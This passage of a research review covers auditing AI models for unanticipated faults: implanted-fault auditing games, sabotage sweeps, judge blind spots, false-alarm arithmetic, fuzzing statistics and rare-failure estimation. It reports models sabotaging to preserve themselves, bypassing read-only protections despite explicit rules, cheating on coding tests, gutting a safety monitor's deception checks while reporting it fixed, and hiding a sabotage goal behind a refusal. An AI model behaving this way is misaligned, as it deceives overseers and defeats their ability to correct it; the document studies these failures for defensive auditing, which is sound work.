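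The gains depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training in concealment, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Interpretability tools helped somewhat on the easiest models and did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the hardest. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one with a fault that arose by accident, so choosing an auditing tool by its average score would be risky.

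A broad sweep can mislead a deep investigation, as results with Petri show. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an early version of Petri with 106 seed instructions on each target and kept the 50 transcripts rated most concerning or bizarre. Agents with these transcripts identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without them. But they identified models with an unusually strong concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without the transcripts.

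Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with only chat. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as the suspicion that the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Most of Petri's seeds at the time were about opportunities for sabotage and had little to do with the 14 behaviours. The seed writers' concerns therefore affected the later investigation as well as the sweep. An auditor who wants a second opinion should probably have some investigators work without seeing the sweep's results.

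Agents can also have useful evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. Petri's summaries of the increasingly excitable model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook this for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An interpretability tool found patterns associated with the inputs and outputs of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

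The setting meant to encourage honesty often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, so agents followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call the overall pattern a "tool-to-agent gap". This gap is a reason to test auditing tools as part of a whole investigation, because a tool that produces good evidence may not improve the auditor's answer.

### Looking for the cause of a failure

Developers can't predict when a model will misbehave again just from knowing that it did so in one scenario. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs a broad sweep and then investigates the causes of misbehavior. The system is based on Petri but looks only for sabotage by AI agents doing coding and research. In its 17 scenarios, the target model has either a reason to protect itself or gain power, or a legitimate goal that it could reach more easily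 by doing something the user wouldn't want.

Petri's usual auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, and sometimes openly pushes the target towards it. Gram's auditor can instead just simulate the setting and watch. With this neutral auditor, Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the work, the rate rose to up to 8% with an auditor that tried to provoke them. Neither is the rate to expect in ordinary use, since every scenario gave the model some incentive for sabotage.

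An investigator agent then takes a run in which the target misbehaved and rebuilds the situation as a fixed test, with the same instructions and tools. It adjusts the test until the misbehaviour reliably recurs. Then it proposes possible causes and changes parts of the test to see which ones affect the misbehaviour.

In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model, and it sometimes acted to preserve itself. The investigator found that removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing a description of the model as a powerful AI in an isolated test environment reduced the rate further. Finding such an effect requires running the same scenario many times. At a true rate of 6.2%, a set of 30 runs would include no sabotage about 15% of the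 time.

In their deeper investigation, Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage fell close to zero when they made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. They attributed much of the sabotage to Gemini playing along with scenarios that seemed fictional and pursuing goals too eagerly. Many of the bad transcripts from the sweep may therefore come from a few underlying faults.

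Those faults may still be harmful. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that a model whose behaviour depends so much on particular phrases is misaligned for that reason alone, because people will never manage to avoid every such phrase. That seems right for a widely used model, since a developer who deletes a sentence from a test still can't stop a customer from putting a similar one in a spreadsheet.

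In another of Lim and Neo's situations, the target had to change a file but found that it was read-only. All three models got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. They might have been ignoring a restriction, or they might have taken it for a technical fault they were supposed to fix. To separate these explanations, Lim and Neo used a simpler follow-up, rerunning the same 100 sessions with an explicit rule against changing read-only files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro stopped getting round the protection completely. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, still did so in 13 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it.

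The three models looked almost identical in the first round, and one well-chosen change revealed the difference. Breadth mattered in this study too, because a different model had the highest failure rate in each of the three situations. Testing only one situation would have been misleading about which model was the most overeager.

### The objection to implanted behaviours

Researchers have to think of a fault before they can implant it. Auditing games may therefore show how well an auditor finds faults that researchers can imagine, and provide little evidence about how well the auditor would find failures nobody has thought of.

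The auditor in a game has to find a fault it didn't anticipate, so a game is a better test than asking whether a tool can detect a behaviour its user has already named. But the people who choose the faults often think like the people who write the seeds and build the tools, and may be the same people. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, refined their tools on models with 6 of the 14 behaviours they later used for the main results.

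Implanted faults could also be easier to find because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave distinctive traces inside it, while a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more diffuse. On the other hand, researchers trained the AuditBench models to deny their faults, which could make those faults harder to find, whereas ChatGPT did not hide its goblins. An audit's success rate could therefore be higher or lower on implanted behaviours than on real ones, so finding 7 of 10 implanted behaviours is not evidence that an audit finds 70% of a model's own faults.

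The scoring is also a problem because it counts only planted failures. Llama had some odd habits before Sheshadri and colleagues changed it, and an agent that reported one of these real failures would be marked wrong. An agent developed to win such games could learn to ignore failures that nobody planted, which are the most important ones to find.

Auditing games help identify weaknesses in an audit. Anthropic's evaluation agent and its investigator both had trouble with models that cheated on programming tests or deliberately did poor research, so developers know to look for those faults some other way. Games can also test a whole audit, as when Anthropic trained three models as saboteurs and had an auditor pick them out.

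Faults that nobody implanted provide better evidence about unanticipated failures. While auditing Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, the breadth-first agent brought out a pattern researchers named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. When two copies of the model talk to each other for long enough, they very often begin to express spiritual bliss. Nobody had trained the model to do this, and it is not an obvious behavior to include in a list of AI risks. Bricken and colleagues count it among the agent's successes on a real model.

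This shows that a broad search can bring out strange behaviour that nobody planted. It is weaker evidence that the search can find rare or subtle behaviour, because this pattern is common in long conversations between copies of the model and striking enough for a reader to recognise without a test. The pattern also appears without the agent, so automation was not the only way to find it.

Anthropic reported more unplanned findings in July 2026. Its researchers thought of deployments in which an AI agent could do harm, simulated them with Petri and read the results. They found concerning behaviour in unaltered models, though in settings that the researchers had imagined.

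The deep investigator has a more mixed record on real models. By Boyer's account, it found that a model would produce harmful content but missed subtler problems, such as blackmail and taking too much initiative. The blackmail counts as a miss only because Anthropic's researchers had already seen a model resort to it in other tests.

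## Recognising a new kind of failure among thousands of results

An audit that produces thousands of transcripts helps only if someone notices the few that contain a new failure. People can't read every transcript, so a language model usually judges them first. The model can miss a failure that nobody described to it, even when the transcript shows it clearly.

### Why a judge misses failures that nobody described

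SWE-bench tests AI agents on repairing known faults in real software projects. Some agents took a shortcut by running git log, a command that lists a project's recorded changes, and copying the official repair from there. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one such command to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about the agent's behaviour was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the shortcut, it recognised the problem at once.

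The first answer was reasonable. Programmers look through a project's history all the time, and doing so was cheating here only because the history contained the answer. A tester who knows this can tell the judge, but then the failure is no longer unanticipated.

A judge can also notice a problem but have no suitable score for recording it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its judge scored each conversation on three things: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the replies. Human review confirmed 30 recurring problems. Half of them, such as losing track of the order or mishandling an allergy, fitted none of the three scores.

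The judge could also write notes about suspected bugs. In 220 conversations, 114 of its notes described faults in the order or its confirmation, and it marked 113 of those as brand-voice problems. None of the notes affected the final pass-or-fail check, which covered only technical breakdowns and a few fixed rules, and all 220 conversations passed. Connecting the scores to the final check would be easy, but any fixed list of scores will leave something out.

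Even a judge with the right instructions may be unable to follow them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that say they have finished a task when they haven't. The researchers measured how often a judge finds a false success more suspicious than a real one, so guessing scores 0.5. In one test, GPT-4o saw only the commands that the agent had sent, and it scored 0.394. After the researchers told it that commands which only read data can't complete a task that requires changing data, its score rose to 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

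### Looking for anything unusual

One remedy is to give the judge a vague criterion as well as specific ones. Anthropic's audits include a score for "unprompted bizarre behavior", which can cover failures that nobody listed. But Zhong and colleagues' question about git log was already open-ended, and the judge still flagged nothing as odd. A vague criterion helps only with behaviour that looks strange without explanation, and it also makes the judge more likely to flag harmless oddities.

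Specific examples can make a good judge worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating on programming tests to the instructions of several judges, and set each judge to flag 5% of honest runs. The examples raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered it from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge. They may have led GPT-5.4-mini to overlook other ways to cheat, although the researchers tried only one set of examples.

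Another approach is to ask how one group of results differs from another, without first deciding what is bad. Zhong and colleagues built a tool that does this in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out the names of files and projects.
2. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings and places them on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each group, such as all the runs of one model, it calculates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density for the other groups.
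4. A person reads examples from the areas where one group stands out.

The tool revealed a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the testers have removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked through project histories unusually often, and those histories still contained the removed code. After the test's maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points.

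The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Test | Share of actions that were clearly cheating | Reading in the tool's order | Reading in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

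Only the Commit0 flaw was a new discovery. The method also needs a suitable comparison, because a form of cheating that is equally common in every group won't stand out. A failure that occurs in a single run won't stand out either, because it won't form a visible cluster. Even the rarest cheating in the table made up about one action in 90, which is common compared with many of the failures that worry developers.

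A developer can make a similar comparison between a new model and an earlier one. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and checked them on 500 new prompts. When one model had extra training on risky financial advice, the method detected that it gave harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs of answers. The method also revealed, without anyone having to ask about tables, that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used them in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version.

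The method failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because the model never stated this assumption in the answers they collected. The method could also miss a rare verbal habit. If a word appears in one answer in 1,000, tripling its use adds only about two mentions to a sample of 1,000 answers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models' internals instead of their answers. Without specifying a topic in advance, they found an internal pattern in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that promoted Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that promoted American exceptionalism. In simulated data with known answers, their method found more of the real differences than the standard version, but usually raised more false alarms. They argue that this is a good trade for a safety audit,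 but that depends on how many false alarms people have time to check.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a million conversations contain 10 real failures. A judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It returns 9 real cases among about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. In general,

share of flags that are real = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

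where *p* is the share of conversations that contain a failure, *t* is the share of failures that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags.

A judge that caught all 10 failures would add only one real case to the flagged results, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones. False alarms also distort estimates of how common a failure is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that they cause most of the error in these estimates when the content is rare. A developer who counted flags here would report about 1,009 failures instead of 10.

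A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic for a difficult judgement. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that looked good on a standard measure. If attackers hijacked 2% of runs, the detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one, and at 0.1%, only one alert in 250 would be real. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models spot bad citations and found that, if 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be fine. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors also suspected so much honest work that, if 1% of projects involved sabotage, only 1.6% of their accusations would be right.

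Reading time grows in proportion to the number of conversations searched. If a person needs five minutes per flag, 1,009 flags take about 84 hours. Reviewing the flags from ten million conversations would take about 840 hours and yield 90 real cases, which might all belong to the same failure mode.

A team with only 84 hours can read a tenth of the flags from the larger search. Suppose another failure occurs once in ten million conversations. In the smaller search, it has about a 10% chance of appearing and the judge catches it 90% of the time, so the team has about a 9% chance of finding it. In the larger search, it should appear about once, but the team will probably not read that flag, so the chance of finding it is still about 9%. Once reading time is the limit, more conversations don't help unless the team also gets better at choosing which ones to read.

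A second, deeper check can do much of this sorting. For example, an investigator agent might rerun each flagged conversation with small changes. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real cases | Harmless conversations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judging | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first judge | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 8 | about 20 | 29% |

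A person can now read everything in under two and a half hours. The second check adds only about 10% to the total cost of judging, even if it costs a hundred times as much per conversation as the first, because so few conversations reach it.

The gain is smaller if both judges tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. The first judge has already removed the easy cases, so the second gets mostly difficult ones. If it wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, about 200 remain. In one batch of coffee orders, Zhang, Wang and Lei followed the first review with a check that tried to refute each finding. It confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems, which is useful but far from the 98% reduction in false alarms assumed here.

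A sceptical check of flagged results is riskier for unknown kinds of failure than for known ones. A second judge that classifies the use of git log as routine will reject a correct flag, and the first judge might have missed the failure for the same reason. Developers should therefore have people read a sample of the rejected flags as well.

It is hard to know how sensitive an audit is to new kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues planned their test of GPT-5.4 on the assumption that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. They acknowledge that their only evidence of its sensitivity is one fairly common behaviour, "calculator hacking", which the audit would have found before release.

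### Anthropic's blind test with three saboteurs

In January 2026 Anthropic tested whether its audits could pick out models that were trying to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three saboteurs and two benign models for an auditor to tell apart.

All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. One benign model was that version itself, and the other was trained further on documents based on Claude's constitution. To make the saboteurs, the researchers told a model to sabotage work for Anthropic and plan its actions in a private scratchpad. They removed these instructions and the scratchpad, then trained the saboteurs on the remaining conversations. The researchers asked for subtle sabotage when making two of the saboteurs, and for as much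 damage as possible when making the third. They also trained one of the two subtle saboteurs on invented documents that gave Claude a motive for turning against Anthropic.

The researchers then ran Petri with the settings of a real audit, using about 700 seed instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Reading even 2,100 transcripts in that time would have left about three seconds for each, so he had to choose which ones to read.

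Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, the most destructive saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the functions that check for deception and self-preservation return nothing, then announced that the monitor was fixed. In another, a different saboteur correctly refused to release an AI model without permission, and a judge that saw only the refusal would have approved. In its reasoning, however, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom to do so later.

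Without Bowman, the audit would have exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Petri almost always correctly flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summary report left these findings out, and the two models' average scores looked much like those of the benign models. The audit lost this evidence even though one of the scores was specifically for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic.

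An average can hide such evidence. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. Those 20 raise the overall average by only 0.08, to 2.08, and ordinary differences between models could easily be larger than that. Bowman instead read the highest-scoring transcripts. The score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful and led him to many of the incriminating examples.

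The averages were less informative than usual because the benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. One benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. The test is therefore better evidence that averages fail when the comparison models also misbehave than that they always fail. But the result still matters, because a new model with one serious fault may well have many minor ones.

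Other features made the saboteurs easier to catch. They sometimes sabotaged coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave Petri more opportunities to find them. The researchers had not trained them to hide from an audit, and a model that recognised the audit might have behaved well throughout. A model that did slightly poor work would be even harder to catch, because each poor result would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which Anthropic's auditing agents have not done effectively.

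The test also involved only one auditor and five models, and Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage. His success shows that a person can quickly find a known kind of failure among thousands of results if the judge ranks them well, but recognising a failure that nobody has described is harder.

### When thousands of failures have one cause

Fuzzers usually detect crashes easily, but they find the same bugs repeatedly. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) measured how much this inflates the results. They collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool. The fuzzers had counted each crash as "unique" because it took a somewhat different path through the code.

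To find the true number of bugs, the researchers built 812 versions of the program from its later history and ran every input on every version. If the same repair stopped a group of inputs from causing errors, those inputs shared a bug. The researchers traced 57,044 of the inputs to nine bugs, so the count of unique crashes overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,300. A second common method, which groups crashes by the last few functions that were running, produced 595 groups, about 66 times the number of bugs.

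Inflated counts can also make one fuzzer look much better than another. In the same experiment, the fuzzer AFLFast produced far more unique crashes than the older AFL but found only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant.

Three of the nine bugs caused about 98% of the crashes, while two others caused only 2 and 10 crashes. Grouping the crashes by function would have hidden the rarest bug, because both of its crashes looked like crashes from other bugs. A tester who kept one example from each group could have thrown away the only evidence of that bug.

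These figures come from a single program, and the inflation varies. Shape of Code's *Benchmarking fuzzers* discusses a study in which eight fuzzers found 77 distinct mistakes in the program JasPer, and estimates that around 98% of fault discoveries are duplicates, which would mean about 50 reports per mistake. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes both overcounting and undercounting of bugs in firmware, the software built into devices. A small change in timing can make one bug look like two. In one device, two separate bugs could damage the same piece of memory and crash the program at the same place, so a common method would count them as one.

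Researchers have been slow to give up these counts. In *Fuzzing and how to evaluate it*, Hicks (2020) checked 15 later fuzzing papers and found that 10 still used unique crashes, although nearly all also compared at least some results with known bugs.

Klees and colleagues could check whether failures were the same by testing one repair at a time. Developers of AI models rarely have such a reliable check, because retraining a model may change many behaviours at once. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could treat a failure as already seen if its embedding is close enough to that of an earlier failure. A strict threshold would split one failure mode into many, while a loose one could group a new failure with familiar ones. Reading several transcripts from each group, including those that fit it least well, is an easy precaution against these errors.

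## Estimating what a search has not found

Suppose a judge has checked 10,000 responses from a chatbot and found no failures. A tester can't tell from these results alone whether the chatbot never fails or fails too rarely for a failure to have appeared yet, but can work out how common failures could still be.

### What a clean result rules out

If each response independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* responses all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

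(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. This gives the rule of three:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a tester checks 10,000 responses and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that rate takes ten times as many tests.

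Finding no failures means little without the number of trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluations, reports zero errors in 20 cases as an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate.

Trials are also easy to miscount. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. If a model failed all 30 attempts at each of 20 hazardous tasks, treating these as 600 independent trials would give a bound of 0.5%. But for predicting whether the model could complete another task of the same type, there are only 20 trials, and the bound is about 14%.

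Some failures are too rare for any practical test to detect reliably. A model that fails once in a million responses passes 10,000 trials about 99% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from a model that never fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge can help by counting borderline answers as failures, which makes the event being measured more common.

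Automated red-teaming concentrates on inputs that are likely to fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search does not show how likely the failure is among ordinary inputs. If one attacker fails ten thousand times, we can put an upper limit on that attacker's success rate, but not on a different attacker's.

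### Using the failures that appeared only once

Most searches find some failures, and the number of times each one appeared is a clue to how many have not been found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate, from the insects they have caught in a rainforest, how many species they haven't caught. In testing, each input is like a caught insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as a path through the code or a failure mode.

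One of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in *n* tests, then

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

If we remove one test at random, its kind of result is missing from the remaining tests only if that kind appeared once, which is true of *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* tests. The next test is compared with *n* tests instead of *n* − 1, so its chance of giving a new kind of result is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

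A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds nobody has seen yet. It also uses *f*<sub>2</sub>, the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice:

unseen kinds ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>)

The formula is exact on average if all the rare kinds are equally common. If each appears λ times on average, the shares of kinds that appear zero times, once and twice are about *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, λ*e*<sup>−λ</sup> and λ<sup>2</sup>*e*<sup>−λ</sup>/2. Squaring the share that appears once and dividing by double the share that appears twice gives the share that never appears. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the formula tends to give too low a number, so the result is best read as a minimum.

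For example, 10,000 tests might reveal 12 failure modes once each, 6 twice each, and others more often. The chance that the next test shows a new failure mode is about 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%. About 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 failure modes remain to be found, each appearing about once in 10,000 tests on average. If real use resembled the tests, about 120,000 of the next 100 million uses would show a failure that testing had missed.

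These results rest on small counts, and by chance the 12 could easily have been 8 or 16. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate. For 10,000 tests, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to be useful when the estimate is 0.12%, but it covers the worst case, and the typical error is much smaller.

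The estimates also depend on how testers group failures. If two of the failures seen once are really the same, *f*<sub>1</sub> falls to 10, *f*<sub>2</sub> rises to 7, and the estimate of unseen failure modes drops from 12 to about 7. If one of the failures seen twice is really two different failures, the estimate rises to about 20. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied both formulas to samples from language models. It grouped the samples by wording, so paraphrases counted as different kinds and the estimated chance of something new was too high.

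*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Grouping the data by activity alone gave 14 kinds of situation. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and increased the estimated share of use for which there was too little data. A tester can therefore make coverage look better or worse just by changing how the data is grouped.

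Testers also often check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which can make an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. Li and colleagues use an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. To study it, they assigned each of 4,961 recorded coding sessions to a failure mode and simulated 1,000 searches that each drew 3,000 sessions at random. They could then calculate the true chance of an unseen failure at every point in a search. A developer looking for unanticipated failures has no complete list of failure modes, so they can't check the bound this way.

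### How the estimates performed on real programs

Böhme tested the formulas by running a version of the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs, ten times each for 100 hours. He counted paths through the code because crashes were too rare. The estimated total number of paths came within 10% of the final figure in the first 12 hours for four programs and took 48 hours to do so for the other two.

But the final figure was also an estimate, made at the end of the 100 hours. For libxml2, the estimates after 48 hours implied a total of roughly 9,900 paths. Böhme continued those runs to 800 hours, by which time they had found more than 10,800 paths on average and were still not clearly levelling off.

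A separate week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, shows how much an estimate can change within a day. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The table compares the number of paths that Chao's formula predicted were still missing with the number the fuzzer later found.

| Time | Paths found so far | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated still missing | Found by the end of the week |
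|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 1,430 | about 450 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 110 | about 300 |

The 12-hour estimate was about three times too high, and the 24-hour estimate was about a third of the true number. An estimate of 110 missing paths out of 5,200 would still have been good enough for deciding whether to stop, but it would have badly misled someone who wanted to know how many were left.

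The formulas assume that the probability of each kind of behaviour stays constant throughout the search. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by keeping inputs that reach new code and building on them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this makes the chance of finding a particular error rise over time. Early estimates can therefore be too low, but the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, because the fuzzer has fewer new inputs to build on.

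The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when one test reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a long, rarely used branch. After 99 tests, 4 pieces of code have each been reached by only one test. The hundredth test enters the branch and raises this number to 1,021, so *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n* rises from 0.04 to more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece of code. In the example, 3 of the 100 tests did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

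AI testers can run into both problems. A red-teaming model that learns from its successes changes the chance of each failure as it goes, much as a fuzzer does. One long agent run can also contain a dozen strange actions that all follow from a single mistake. An estimate is probably safer if it comes from a separate batch of tests with a fixed generator and counts runs instead of actions.

The accuracy of these methods on large programs is hard to judge because nobody knows how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) proposes generating large artificial programs for which the amount of reachable code is known. As with implanted behaviours in AI models, the results may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

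### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The methods above use only the failures that appeared. Jones and colleagues also use queries that nearly caused one. They measure each query's elicitation probability, then forecast how high the highest one would be in a much larger set of queries:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in a small test set.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
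3. They take the ten highest scores and note what share of all the queries scored at least that high.
4. They plot the logarithm of this share against the score, fit a straight line, and extend it to much smaller shares, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the plot is nearly straight for high enough scores.

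For example, if the line gives an elicitation probability of 0.1% for the top query in 100 and 1% for the top query in 1,000, then under the straight-line rule each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures. The forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries is likely to include one that produces a failure about one time in eight.

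The method samples each input repeatedly to predict what a search over far more inputs would find. Repeating inputs is still never the better way to find a failure. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries takes about as much compute as trying 100,000 queries once each, and the broader search might find the failure directly. Repeating queries is useful when the developer needs to know about many more queries than anyone could test.

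Some ways of measuring an elicitation probability take less computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it requires access to the model's word probabilities and leaves out every other way of giving the same information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another method, which alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from this unsafe version, and then corrects for the change. It can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

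### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Some forecasts must therefore have been very far off.

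A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic test. The researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce the harmful information more than half the time.

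None of these tests involved a set more than a thousand times larger than the sample, but a service that handles billions of queries would need a much longer extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains how the line can be badly inaccurate. Suppose one query in 20,000 is of an unusual type that nearly always causes the failure. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of this type, in which case the line describes only the other queries. A set of 100,000 will contain about five. An unanticipated trigger could easily be like this, with no near misses to warn of it.

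Jones and colleagues also tested whether forecasts could help a red-teamer choose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write attacks. They assumed that each Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries per model, they forecast which model would produce the single most effective query if it had the whole budget. In one case, Sonnet's queries were better and improved faster as their number grew, but the forecast correctly favoured Haiku with ten times as many queries.

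Across 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecast picked the right model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time, so the gain was modest. When the two models' best queries differed in effectiveness by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. This is more encouraging, because a wrong choice matters little when the results are similar.

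### What the estimates assume

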